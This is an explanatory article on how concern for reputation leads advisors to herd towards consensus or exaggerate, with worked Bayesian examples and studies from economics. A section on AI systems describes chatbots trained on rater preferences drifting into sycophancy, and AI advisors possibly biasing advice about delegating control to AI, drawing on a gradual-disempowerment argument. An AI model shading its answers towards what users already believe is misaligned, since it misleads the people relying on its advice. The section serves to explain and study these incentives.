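# Reputational incentives of advisors to herd or to stand out

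## How concern for reputation can bend advice

An advisor's reputation is what other people believe about how well informed the advisor is. Consultants, security analysts, economic forecasters and expert witnesses all depend partly on such beliefs for their income, so their advice both helps somebody decide and serves as evidence about the advisor. Economists have studied this second function since the early 1980s and have found that advisors who want to look well informed often don't report honestly what they know. They can shift their advice towards received opinion, away from it, or towards whatever can never prove them wrong. More recently, a few economists have applied the same theory to AI chatbots.

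An advisor is a person, firm or AI system that gives a recommendation or forecast to a client, who has to make a decision. The evaluator judges the advisor's ability and rewards it. The evaluator is often the client, but sometimes an employer, a market, a human rater who scores an AI system's answers during training, or a benchmark. The prior is the view of the question that everyone shares before the advisor speaks. The signal is the advisor's private evidence, which the evaluator lacks. Ability is how accurate the advisor's signals tend to be. Reputation here means the probability that the evaluator currently assigns to the advisor having high ability. This set-up is close to that of *Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006), where an expert sees a signal and sends a message, and an evaluator later compares the message with what happened.

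### How an evaluator changes its mind

Suppose the evaluator thinks an advisor equally likely to have high or low ability. A high-ability advisor's signal is right 80 per cent of the time. A low-ability advisor's signal is a coin toss. The advisor reports its signal, the truth comes out, and Bayes' rule gives the new reputation:

- after a correct report, (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.65, or about 0.62;
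- after a wrong report, (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.10 / 0.35, or about 0.29.

Giving an opinion does not lower this advisor's reputation on average, even though a mistake lowers it by 21 points and a success raises it by only 12. The advisor is right 65 per cent of the time, so its average new reputation is 0.65 × 0.62 + 0.35 × 0.29, which rounds to the original 0.50. The average stays the same because an evaluator who reasons correctly cannot expect to change its mind in a particular direction.

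Concern for reputation can distort advice because the advisor has seen its signal and the evaluator hasn't. Suppose everyone begins 90 per cent sure that the answer to a question is yes, and the advisor's signal says no. The advisor does not know its own ability, so it treats the signal as 65 per cent reliable and concludes that yes is still 83 per cent likely. If the evaluator takes reports at face value, reporting "no" gives the advisor an expected reputation of 0.34, and reporting "yes" gives 0.56, so the advisor says yes. This can hurt the client. An honest "no" would have lowered the client's confidence from 90 to 83 per cent, and a client who needs 85 per cent before going ahead would have stopped.

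Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the problem is general. Advisors can typically gain the best reputation by reporting a signal other than the one they saw. An evaluator who understands this will discount their reports, but discounting them does not recover the evidence the advisors left out.

### Career concerns

The suspicion that concern for reputation can bend advice is much older than the models. In chapter 12 of *The General Theory* (1936), John Maynard Keynes discussed long-term investors who answer to committees, boards or banks. He wrote that most people see such an investor as eccentric and rash. If he succeeds, that only confirms their belief that he is rash, and if he fails in the short run, people will show him little mercy. Keynes concluded that worldly wisdom teaches that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to ...".

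Keynes's claim goes further than the arithmetic above, in which being right always helps, because his boards judge temperament as well as accuracy. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, later showed that managers may copy one another even when the labour market judges them on ability alone.

An advisor has career concerns when it cares how its present advice will affect evaluators' beliefs about its ability. The economist Bengt Holmström first modeled career concerns formally, in work that dates from 1982. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström 1999) begins with effort rather than advice. A manager's output each year is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Nobody knows the talent, including the manager, and no contract ties pay to results, so employers pay in advance whatever they expect the manager to produce. If the job lasted one year, the manager would have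 no reason to work. Over many years, this year's output affects next year's estimate of talent, and so next year's pay. Employers know how much effort to expect and subtract it when they estimate talent, so they would underestimate a manager who slackened. The manager therefore keeps working until the record is so long that another good year would barely change the estimate.

Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that reputation alone would often keep managers honest and hard-working. Holmström found this correct only under narrow assumptions. The manager must be indifferent to risk and care about the future as much as the present, and the manager's talent must keep changing so that there is always more to learn about it. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some mathematical errors in this part of Holmström's analysis and found that the results stayed qualitatively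 the same.

The second half of Holmström's paper is more relevant to advice. Here the manager looks through a pool of investment projects that nobody else can see, and proposes one or none. The result of a proposed project would reveal something about the manager's talent. As in the calculation above, the manager's expected reputation after the result equals the reputation beforehand, so proposing a project adds risk without raising expected reputation. A manager who dislikes risk therefore does best to report that no project was worth doing, which the firm cannot disprove. The manager gives no weight to a project's profits, only to how sharply its result would reveal talent, and is most comfortable with projects whose failure would have some outside excuse.

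Holmström then drops the assumption that managers dislike risk and supposes instead that only the manager knows how good a project is. Employers judge a failure by the standard of the average project that managers propose. A manager whose project is barely better than even therefore expects to lose by proposing it, and waits for a stronger one. Employers come to expect stronger projects, which makes managers more selective still, until nobody proposes anything. This extreme result comes from a bare example, and Holmström lists reasons why real cases should be milder. Pay may rise steeply enough with perceived talent to make the gamble attractive. Concern for reputation may also lead managers who know that employers undervalue them to take risks to prove their talent.

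### Herding with nobody watching

Advisors may agree because they infer information from one another's choices, rather than to protect their reputations. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing one after another between neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51 per cent chance that A is better and a 49 per cent chance that B is. Each person also has a private signal of equal quality, and 99 of the 100 signals favour B. The one person whose signal favours A chooses first and goes there. The second person infers the first person's signal, sees that it cancels her own, and also goes to A because the initial odds slightly favour it. She would have chosen A whatever her signal, so the third person learns nothing new from her choice and is in the same position she was. The same is true of everyone after them, so all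 100 eat at A, although their signals taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) worked out the same logic independently in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. They call the stage at which people's actions no longer depend on their own signals an informational cascade. In their simplest version, people in a queue each adopt or reject something, and the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is below 0.1 per cent even if the signals are barely better than noise. With signals that are right 65 per cent of the time, their formula gives the crowd about a 31 per cent chance of settling on the wrong action. A person deciding alone would be wrong 35 per cent of the time, so seeing what others chose helps very little.

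This is statistical herding, in which people follow others because the others' choices carry information. It is often sensible, and learning from others can also pool information efficiently, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) note in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of thirty years of such work. In reputational herding, people ignore or underweight their own signal and agree with the consensus in order to look able. Banerjee distinguishes the two as most later writers have. In the restaurant story each person bears the full consequences of the choice, whereas Scharfstein and Stein's managers are rewarded for convincing someone else that they are right.

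The two kinds of herding need different remedies. Asking diners for their signals would be enough, because they have no reason to lie, but an advisor with a reputation to protect does have a reason and may only give a more polished version of the consensus. Reputational herding can also occur when there are no earlier advisors to copy. The advisor who said yes in the earlier example was following only the prior. The two kinds can also occur together. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, experts who care about their reputations speak in turn, each learning from those before, and eventually stop conveying any information while the question is still open.

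Hirshleifer and Teoh (2001), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, caution that people may act alike merely because the same outside influence reached each of them separately, which is known as clustering. They also allow that reputation can lead people to act differently from one another. An advisor is exaggerating, or anti-herding, when it reports a view further from the prior or the consensus than its evidence warrants.

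### Five questions to ask of any advisor

Which way an advisor's reputation pushes depends on facts about its situation that an outsider can often discover.

1. Who judges it? The evaluator need not be the client, and what the evaluator already knows limits what the advisor can get away with. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, give the example of a judge who knows that Roman numerals had no zero, and who can therefore catch a sham historian of Rome in some false claims but not in others.

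2. Does the evaluator see the outcome, and when? Verification is the evaluator's check of advice against the truth. Some evaluators check at a constant rate, others mainly when the advice surprises them. If the truth never arrives, or arrives after the evaluator has handed out the rewards, the evaluator can compare the advice only with what it already believed, and agreement then passes for accuracy. Hörner and Onuchic cite earlier work on the press along these lines, in which media companies lean hardest towards their audience's prior when the audience has few other sources.

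3. Does the advisor know its own ability? One that knows it is good may want to show it, as Holmström's undervalued managers do. Self-knowledge does not bring honesty back, though. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a companion paper called *Reputational cheap talk* (2006), found that truthful reporting typically still fails when experts have private information about their own accuracy.

4. Does it gain from esteem, or from beating a rival? Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, compare the two. Forecasters who want the market to think well of them, and whom the market expects to be honest, shade their forecasts towards the prior. Forecasters in a winner-take-all contest spread out too far, since a correct forecast that everyone shared wins little. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, fit both motives into a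 single framework, together with plain bias. Hörner and Onuchic add that an evaluator who has to pick one of two speakers is free to decide how to break ties, and that this freedom can be enough to keep the better-informed speaker honest.

5. Does one kind of advice leave no record? In the model of Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, a risky course ends in a visible success or failure, while the safe course reveals nothing and leaves the expert's reputation where it was. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025) traces the resulting distortion to that one feature. Reputational conservatism is recommending the safe option too often for this reason.

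### What reputation means for an AI system

An AI system draws no salary and may not care what anyone thinks of it, but it can still have a reputation in two senses. First, the company that sells it has a reputation with buyers, who can switch to a competitor, so the company will shape the system with them in mind. Second, developers use people's judgements of the system's answers to train it. They commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, then adjust the system to make the preferred kind more likely. If evaluators like confident or agreeable answers, the system drifts towards giving them without anyone intending it.

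Hörner and Onuchic model chatbots that are rewarded only for seeming to have the facts and are neither hostile nor deliberately deceptive. They also cite evidence that people's recorded preferences favour answers that match what the user already believes. Training on such preferences can produce sycophancy, meaning the chatbot reports a view closer to the user's own than the evidence warrants.

The advice that helps an AI developer's reputation can differ from the advice that training rewards. A business that has relied on an AI advisor for two years has seen how some of the advice turned out, while a rater comparing two answers during training usually has only the answers.

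Concern for reputation could also affect advice about AI itself. A company may ask an AI advisor how many of its decisions to hand over to AI systems, and a government may ask how hard to race a rival state in building them. Concern for reputation might make the advisor honestly cautious, or it might keep the advisor close to a consensus among AI advisors, which could be an aggressive one. It might also push each advisor to give bold, contrarian advice in order to stand out.

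Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why advice on delegation could matter a great deal. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well at present, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human labour and thought. As AI takes over the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. AI systems may also pursue more effectively whatever bad outcomes the economy or the state already rewards. Failures in one system also spread to others, as when companies use their wealth to shape policy. The process ends with people unable to command resources or affect what happens, even though no AI system ever seized power.

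Competition drives this drift. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that give it up, and states face similar pressure from other states. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to keep making the formal decisions while asking AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. They also argue that making each AI system faithful to its designers' intentions would not be enough, because every firm and ministry could use perfectly obedient tools to follow its own local incentives, and the drift would continue.

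Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives, and they list most of the measures of human influence that would test their argument as still to be developed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this family of scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But if the argument is even roughly right, an AI advisor that leans towards delegation adds to an already strong pressure to delegate. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, a firm that delegates too little finds out quickly, when its competitors overtake it, while an economy that delegates too much may grow for years in a way that masks the loss of human control. An evaluator who scores advice by its early results would therefore mark down an advisor who is cautious about delegation before one who recommends too much of it.

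## When it pays an advisor to agree

In Scharfstein and Stein's model of copying managers, two managers choose in turn whether to invest. The second manager knows what the first chose, and so does the labour market, which later rates each manager's information by comparing the choice with how the investment turned out. The same logic applies if the managers only advise a client who puts up the money. In what follows, Anna advises first, and Ben advises after hearing her recommendation.

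### Anna, Ben and a risky project

Anna and Ben, like the advisor in the earlier example, are each equally likely to be smart, with signals that are right 80 per cent of the time, or not smart, with signals that are right half the time. Each therefore treats a signal as 65 per cent reliable. Everyone initially gives the project a 60 per cent chance of success. The client earns 1 if it succeeds and loses 2 if it fails, so the client should invest only when the chance of success is above two-thirds.

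If evaluators take advice at face value, being right again brings a reputation of 0.62 and being wrong 0.29. What each advisor can expect depends on how likely success looks after the signal:

| Advisor's situation | Chance of success | Expected reputation from "invest" | Expected reputation from "don't invest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, good signal | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Anna, bad signal | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
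| Ben, good signal, after Anna's "invest" | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Ben, bad signal, after Anna's "invest" | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Ben, good signal, after Anna's "don't invest" | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Ben, bad signal, after Anna's "don't invest" | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Anna does best by being honest, whichever signal she has. Her advice is also worth following, since a client who invests on her recommendation earns 0.21 on average, and one who invested against it would lose 0.66.

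Ben faces a conflict when Anna has said "invest" and his own signal is bad. The two signals are equally reliable, so they cancel out, and he puts the chance that the investment is good at 60 per cent, as he did before either signal. Agreeing gives him an expected reputation of 0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.29, or about 0.48. Dissenting gives him 0.4 × 0.62 + 0.6 × 0.29, or about 0.42. He therefore says "invest", although the client can expect to lose 0.2 by investing (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2).

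Ben's own estimate of the chance that he is smart is also 0.42, because a signal that goes against the likelier outcome is a mild sign of a poor source. If he reported the signal honestly, he would pass this bad news on to the evaluator, whereas agreeing lets him hide it.

Evaluators who understand Ben's position will come to see that he would say "invest" with either signal, so they will learn nothing from hearing it and leave his reputation at 0.50. Ben therefore gains nothing in the end, and the 0.48 and 0.42 only show why honesty cannot last. But the client loses, because after Anna's "invest" Ben has a bad signal 43 per cent of the time, and an honest warning would then save the client 0.2. The client would earn 0.29 on average if Ben were honest, but earns only the 0.21 from Anna's advice if he always agrees.

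If Anna instead says "don't invest", a good signal brings Ben back to 60 per cent. Success is still the better bet, so he contradicts her. He leans towards whichever outcome looks likelier after his own signal, not towards Anna's opinion as such. With signals that are 65 per cent reliable, an advisor reports honestly as long as the belief everyone shares just before the advice lies between 35 and 65 per cent. The starting belief of 60 per cent is inside that range, as is the 45 per cent that follows Anna's "don't invest", but the 74 per cent that follows her "invest" is not.

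### Whether smart advisors must make the same mistakes

Scharfstein and Stein did not get herding in this way. They assumed that smart managers tend to see the same thing, and so tend to be wrong together, while the signals of poor managers are unrelated noise. Without this assumption, they wrote, their herding results would not go through. Their reason was that it allows a manager to share the blame. Take the extreme case in which any two smart advisors always receive the same signal, and keep the other numbers as before. Ben's reputation then depends on whether he had company:

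| How Ben's advice turned out | Reputation if errors are independent | Reputation if smart advisors see the same signal |
|---|---|---|
| Right, along with Anna | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Right, alone | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Wrong, along with Anna | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Wrong, alone | 0.29 | 0.13 |

When smart advisors see the same signal, being wrong together hardly hurts an advisor's reputation, because both could be smart and have seen the same misleading signal. Being wrong alone badly damages it. An advisor who is right alone also gains less reputation than one who is right along with the other, since the disagreement shows that at least one of them is not smart. Keynes's point about the reputational advantage of failing conventionally therefore holds even if the board doesn't dislike eccentrics.

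In the symmetric version of Scharfstein and Stein's model, the starting belief is even, so if Anna and Ben have opposite signals, Ben's belief remains at 50 per cent. With independent errors, he expects a reputation of 0.45 whether he agrees or dissents, so he has no reason to lie. With shared errors, he expects 0.56 from agreeing and 0.33 from dissenting. Scharfstein and Stein therefore had reason to think that herding depended entirely on shared errors.

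Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a published comment on the article, showed that the even starting belief was the reason advisors with independent errors did not herd. Scharfstein and Stein had chosen it so that a manager could learn nothing about his own ability from his signal alone. No other starting belief has this property. If the starting belief is 51 per cent, Ben strictly prefers to agree when he holds a bad signal after Anna's "invest", even if the advisors' errors are entirely independent. The property also cannot hold for both advisors, because Anna's advice shifts the belief that Ben starts from. Ottaviani and Sørensen add that an even starting belief does not prevent herding once signals can take more than two values. In their example, some signals are blank. Ben may ignore his evidence completely if blanks are rare enough, and he still uses it inefficiently if they are common.

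Scharfstein and Stein published a two-page reply in the same issue, but the first table above supports the central point, since Ben herds in it even though it assumes independent errors. Shared errors make agreeing much more attractive. With a starting belief of 60 per cent and a bad signal after Anna's "invest", Ben's advantage from agreeing grows from 0.07 to 0.28. Shared errors can also lead him to follow Anna against the starting belief. If she says "don't invest" and he has a good signal, he now expects 0.54 from agreeing with her and 0.37 from contradicting her. Advisors with shared errors may therefore follow whoever spoke first, rather than drift towards what people already believe, as advisors with independent errors do.

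Herding does require shared errors in some cases. One is when the advisors judge unrelated projects, so Ben learns nothing about his own from Anna's advice. Another is when some signals are conclusive, because no consensus can outweigh proof. The most important case in practice is an advisor with some idea of its own ability. Suppose the starting belief is even and Ben has private grounds for thinking he is smart. If errors are independent, he becomes willing to dissent once he puts the chance that he is smart at about 55 per cent. If smart advisors see the same signal, he must put it at about 67 per cent. Advisors who know their ability well may even exaggerate.

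The dispute also affects how to read a record of advice. If herding needed shared errors, analysts making the same mistakes would suggest that they had the same poor information. Ottaviani and Sørensen's result means that the analysts may instead have had different information, which some of them suppressed.

### Evidence that comes in degrees

Ben has only two signals, so for him a lie is a large step. Most evidence comes in degrees, and an advisor can shade it slightly. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen let the signal vary continuously. (Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff.) With continuous signals, honest reporting typically fails. There are exceptions, but an arbitrarily small change in the prior, or in how much the advisor values each level of reputation, can eliminate them.

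Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2 per cent, but an economist's private evidence, taken alone, points to 4 per cent. If the shared expectation and her evidence are equally precise, her best estimate is 3 per cent. Evaluators think well of forecasters whose evidence was close to the truth, which she expects to be near 3. In the standard version of this example, with bell-shaped uncertainty, she therefore does best if the evaluator believes her evidence pointed to 3. A client who also believed this would average 3 with the original 2 and plan for growth of 2.5 per cent, raising the original forecast by only half as much as her evidence justifies. Ottaviani and Sørensen attribute this bias to the fear that an extreme prediction will look like the product of noise.

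Advisors report honestly in two special cases. If an advisor's evidence is either exactly right or pure noise, any answer other than the one the evidence points to is almost certain to be wrong, so the advisor gains nothing by lying. And if nobody has a prior view, there is no expected answer to lean towards.

An evaluator who knows about the shading cannot undo it, because if the evaluator could work out the economist's exact evidence from her forecast, she would again want the evaluator to infer something else. Only coarse statements are credible, such as "growth will be higher than people think". They do not mislead the client on average, since the client knows how to read them, but they leave out much of what the advisor knows. Advisors who value reputation in proportion to its size gain nothing from this either, since their average reputation is the same as it would have been with full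 honesty.

In *Professional advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen work out how coarse an advisor's statements have to be in a model simple enough to solve. At most two different messages can carry information, and they amount to "up" and "down". In the model, the truth x and the advisor's signal s both lie between −1 and 1, and ability t lies between 0 and 1. The probability density of the signal is (1 + stx)/2. The sign of s gives the direction of the evidence, and its distance from zero gives the strength. With t = 0, every signal is equally likely whatever the truth is.

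The reason is clearest when the prior is centred on zero. If an advisor has signal s and sends a message that the evaluator takes to mean an average signal of m, the advisor expects a payoff of (m − s) × k(m), where k falls as m rises and is zero at m = 0. If two messages are in use, an advisor with some signal between their averages must be indifferent between them. This is possible only if one average is negative and the other positive. Since this holds for every pair of messages, at most two can be in use.

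To see what the client loses, suppose that the truth is either +1 or −1 with equal odds and that average ability is 0.5. An advisor with a signal of 0.05 privately puts the chance of "up" at 51 per cent, and one with a signal of 0.95 puts it at 74 per cent. Both say "up", so the client cannot tell them apart and estimates the chance at about 63 per cent. A client who needs a chance of two-thirds before investing will therefore do nothing, even though the second advisor's evidence would justify investing. Ottaviani and Sørensen open their article with a remark from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* that economists are better at predicting the direction of events than their magnitude. In their model, economists might know the magnitude but be unable to convey it.

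In this example no advice, not even "up" or "down", is credible once the prior for "up" rises above 50.7 per cent or falls below 49.3. If the prior is above two-thirds or below one-third, no advisor is credible, however good their reputation. These limits are so tight because of the particular shape of the signal. Ottaviani and Sørensen construct another signal that supports three messages, and with bell-shaped uncertainty an advisor can always at least say "above" or "below" what people expected. The exact number of messages should not be taken too seriously, but advice loses detail whatever that number is.

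### When the truth seldom comes out

Unlike the evaluators discussed so far, newspaper readers often don't learn what happened. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) ask in *Media Bias and Reputation* what a newspaper will print when it wants such readers to think it accurate. They observe that people reasonably doubt a source that contradicts what they firmly believe. A reader who sees a report that scientists have achieved cold fusion, for example, will probably conclude that the newspaper has poor information or poor judgement. In a well-known psychology experiment, people rated studies of the death penalty as more convincing and better done when the results supported their own view. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that someone reasoning correctly about the quality of a source could do the same, though psychologists often treat this as a bias.

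In their model a few newspapers always know the truth and print it. The others receive a signal that is right with probability π and may print what they like. Readers give one answer, say that a war is going well, a probability θ above one-half. If readers never learn the truth, they can judge a newspaper only by what it prints. A perfect newspaper would report that the war is going well with probability θ. An ordinary one that reported its signals honestly would do so less often, because some of its signals are wrong, and bad news would therefore mark it as ordinary. To blend in, it has to turn some of its bad news into good. The share of bad news that it turns round is

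(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π].

The more firmly readers believe something, the more often a newspaper hides evidence against it. For example, a newspaper whose signals are right 80 per cent of the time hides 9 per cent of the bad news it receives if readers give good news a 60 per cent chance, and 29 per cent if they give it a 75 per cent chance.

A newspaper has less reason to slant its report when readers may learn the truth, because slanting then risks exposure. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that slanting decreases as readers become more likely to learn the truth, and that it stops above some threshold. The threshold can be high. If readers' prior is 60 per cent, the 80-per-cent-accurate newspaper becomes fully honest once they learn the truth 22 per cent of the time, but if their prior is 75 per cent, they must learn it 71 per cent of the time. These figures assume that perfect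 newspapers are rare, that profits rise in proportion to reputation, and that the newspaper shares its readers' prior. Occasional checks that keep advisors honest on an open question may therefore do little on a question that most people consider settled.

Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore expect little slant in weather forecasts, sports predictions and stock tips, and more in reports on foreign wars, tax policy or the evidence on global warming. As some support, they note that local sports columnists do not excessively favour the home team when they forecast results, and that before the 2000 American election, television news treated Bush and Gore more equally in markets with more competition. Competition matters in their model because a rival may expose a slanted report. These comparisons fit the theory but are a much weaker test of it than an experiment, since markets with more competition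 differ in other ways too.

Sometimes the advice determines whether anyone learns the truth. Camara and Dupuis (2019), in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, give the example of a critic who pans a little-known director's film, so that few people see it and find out whether she was right. They show that a better reputation can make such an advisor less credible, because an admired critic can keep more people away. In their model, this happens when the audience already expects the film to be poor, so a critic who pans it is also agreeing with them.

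### The pull to agree in the laboratory

Outside a laboratory, researchers can rarely see what an advisor privately knew, which makes it hard to tell honest agreement from herding. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, avoided this problem by supplying the private information themselves. In their main experiment, 94 participants at Bocconi University in Milan played 64 rounds, some as reporters and the rest as evaluators.

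Each round used a ball with an outer shell and a hidden core, each either blue or orange. The core stood for the truth and the shell for the reporter's signal. The ball was equally likely to come from an informative urn, where shell and core always matched, or an uninformative one, where the shell's colour was unrelated to the core's. The reporter sent a colour to the evaluator, who then saw the core and estimated the chance that the ball had come from the informative urn. Reporters earned more when this estimate was higher, while evaluators earned more when it was accurate. Reporters could report an orange shell as blue but had to report a blue shell truthfully, and they chose how they would report before seeing the ball.

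In some rounds six in ten cores were blue, and in others eight in ten. When six in ten are blue, a reporter who sees an orange shell should think the core is orange with probability two-thirds, so honest reporting can benefit the reporter. When eight in ten are blue, that probability is only 43 per cent, and a reporter facing evaluators who reason correctly should always say "blue".

Once participants had some experience, reporters chose the honest plan 49 per cent of the time with six blue cores and 37 per cent of the time with eight. They were more honest when the truth was more uncertain, as the theory implies, but the difference was modest, and about half of the plans were dishonest even where honesty could have paid. About 41 per cent of reporters mostly misreported in both conditions, 30 per cent were mostly honest in both, and only 15 per cent switched from honesty to misreporting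 as the prior became more lopsided. Meloso and colleagues suggest that the consistently honest group may dislike lying, a motive the theory leaves out.

Evaluators departed from the theory more clearly. They ranked the outcomes sensibly, giving the most credit for a correct "orange" and the least for a wrong one. But a report of "blue" reveals less about the reporter when lying is common, so evaluators should have reacted less to whether it was correct with eight blue cores than with six, and they reacted more. After a "blue" that turned out wrong, they put the chance of the informative urn at 35 per cent with six blue cores and 30 per cent with eight. Given how reporters behaved, the right figures were 40 and 44. Meloso and colleagues found that evaluators behaved as though they assumed correct reports were honest and wrong ones were lies.

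This mistake reduced the profit from lying, but mainly in the rounds with eight blue cores, where lying was still much more profitable than honesty. With six, honesty was slightly more profitable, but reporters could easily have missed the difference. In theory, honesty is more profitable with six blue cores only if evaluators believe that more than four in seven reporters are honest, and in fact fewer were.

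To test whether trust was the obstacle, Meloso and colleagues replaced the evaluators with computers programmed to assume that reporters were honest and to reason correctly from that assumption. With six blue cores, the share of honest plans rose by 17 percentage points, to about two-thirds. With eight, it hardly changed, as the theory implies. Computers that started with no assumption and learned from experience had no effect in either condition. Most reporters could therefore learn to be honest when honesty clearly benefited them, but human evaluators did not give them a clear enough reason to be.

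The experiment tests whether a single advisor, who has only one possible lie, is pulled towards the prior. It does not test whether Ben copies Anna, or whether sharing the blame makes him copy her more.

### Signs of a pull to agree

An advisor's reputation will usually benefit from agreeing with the consensus if the advisor would still think it more likely right than wrong after receiving evidence against it. This is true even if the evaluator always learns the truth. It applies to advisors with weak evidence on a question that seems nearly settled, and to those who speak after someone with a better reputation. Suppose an investment is at first thought equally likely to be good or bad, advisors' errors are independent, and evaluators are 90 per cent sure that Anna is smart. Her advice to invest raises the shared belief that the investment is good to 77 per cent. Ben's belief is still 64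 per cent after a bad signal of his own, so he agrees. The order of speaking matters because each speaker who is believed adds to the consensus that the next one has to contradict.

If evaluators seldom learn the truth in time to reward an advisor for being right, a much weaker consensus is enough to make agreeing worthwhile, and the advisor may lean towards a view that it privately thinks is probably wrong. The evaluator's own prior determines which way the advisor leans, so an advisor with a sceptical evaluator and an enthusiastic client will lean towards scepticism.

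Advisors are also more likely to benefit from agreeing when they share sources, especially if evaluators compare them with one another. When able advisors rely on the same data and methods, an evaluator can reasonably forgive a mistake they all made but judge a single advisor's mistake harshly. The incentive to agree is also stronger for advisors who have little idea how good they are, such as newcomers, because they have no private confidence to weigh against the consensus.

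Agreement alone is weak evidence of herding. After Anna says "invest", an honest Ben would agree with her 57 per cent of the time, because good signals tend to occur together when a project is good. A herding Ben would agree every time, and it takes more than one project to tell the two apart.

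## When it pays an advisor to disagree

Ben sided with Anna partly because he did not know how good he was. If an advisor knows its own ability but the evaluator doesn't, the evaluator can learn about that ability from how far the advisor departs from what everyone already thinks. This gives even a mediocre advisor a reason to depart from it.

### How boldness passes for ability

Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2 per cent, and two economists each have private evidence that, taken alone, points to 4. One knows that her evidence is good, and the other knows that hers is poor. With bell-shaped (normal) uncertainty, the best forecast is a weighted average of the evidence and the prior. The weight on the evidence is τ/(τ + ν), where τ is the precision of the evidence, ν is the precision of the prior, and precision means one divided by the variance. Let ν be 1, and let τ be 3 for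 the able economist and 1/3 for the other. Their honest forecasts are:

- able: ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 2 = 3.5 per cent;
- less able: ¼ × 4 + ¾ × 2 = 2.5 per cent.

Poor evidence varies more than good evidence, but the less able economist gives hers so little weight that her honest forecasts stay closer to the prior. Their standard deviation around the prior is 0.5 points, compared with 0.87 for the able economist's. Ottaviani and Sørensen attribute the incentive to exaggerate to this difference.

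If an evaluator thinks able and less able economists are equally common and assumes that both are honest, then before the outcome is known, a forecast of 2 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of coming from an able economist, compared with 45 per cent for a forecast of 2.5 and 92 per cent for one of 3.5. The less able economist would therefore like to make the bold forecast of 3.5. Even if the evaluator will compare the forecast with the outcome before judging her, when her evidence points to 4 she can still expect a better reputation from the bold forecast (0.66) than from her honest one (0.40). Evaluators who recognise this incentive will discount bold forecasts, which can push an able economist to make even bolder ones.

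The incentive to exaggerate depends on how precise the prior is. If the prior were a hundredth as precise, the two economists would put weights of 99.7 and 97 per cent on their evidence, and the distance of a forecast from the prior would be almost no guide to ability. Marinovic and colleagues conclude that forecasters who know their own precision exaggerate when the prior is precise and lean towards the middle when it is imprecise.

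### Newcomers and veterans

In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, Prendergast and Stole (1996) model a manager who invests in the same project year after year and knows how precise her information is. The market sees her decisions but not whether they were right, so it judges her by how she changes her mind. At first she exaggerates her information to look like a fast learner. Later she becomes too conservative and won't change her investments when new information arrives.

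The two economists show why the same motive can have opposite effects. Suppose they keep forecasting the same long-run growth rate, and each receives a fresh piece of evidence every year, as good or as poor as her first. The typical change in their honest forecasts, in percentage points, is:

| Forecast | Able economist | Less able economist |
|---|---|---|
| First (change from the prior) | 0.87 | 0.50 |
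| Second | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Third | 0.21 | 0.32 |

A big first move suggests ability, because only good evidence justifies it, but a big later move suggests the lack of it, because an able advisor would already have been nearly right. An advisor who wants to look able therefore has reason to overreact at first and then change too little. Prendergast and Stole stress that this incentive comes purely from what the market learns about competence, and does not require rewards that favour or punish risk.

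Avery and Chevalier (1999), in *Herding over the career*, reach nearly the reverse conclusion about age. Their managers herd when they have no private information about their own ability, and inefficiently anti-herd when they have enough of it. Since people learn how good they are by working, managers should move from herding to anti-herding as they gain experience. Ottaviani and Sørensen side with this prediction for forecasters, and mention findings that older forecasters stray further from the consensus and that older fund managers invest more boldly. The two theories need not conflict, because Prendergast and Stole's veteran is defending an earlier answer to the same question, while a forecaster faces a new question every year.

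The result changes if Ben knows whether he is smart. With the earlier numbers, a 60 per cent starting belief and independent errors, Anna's advice to invest raises the shared belief to 74 per cent. If Ben is smart, a bad signal lowers his estimate to 41 per cent, and he honestly advises against investing. If he isn't, his signal is a coin toss, and the honest course is to defer to Anna every time. But then only a smart Ben would ever say "don't invest", and saying it would earn him a perfect reputation even if the project succeeded. So a Ben who isn't smart has to dissent sometimes, with no useful evidence for doing so. His incentives balance when he dissents about a third of the time.

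In this example, a client who takes Ben's advice after Anna's "invest" earns 0.31 on average, compared with 0.21 when Ben always agrees. The client gains because a smart Ben now passes on what he knows. False dissent by a Ben who isn't smart reduces this gain, since the client would earn 0.35 if he deferred to Anna.

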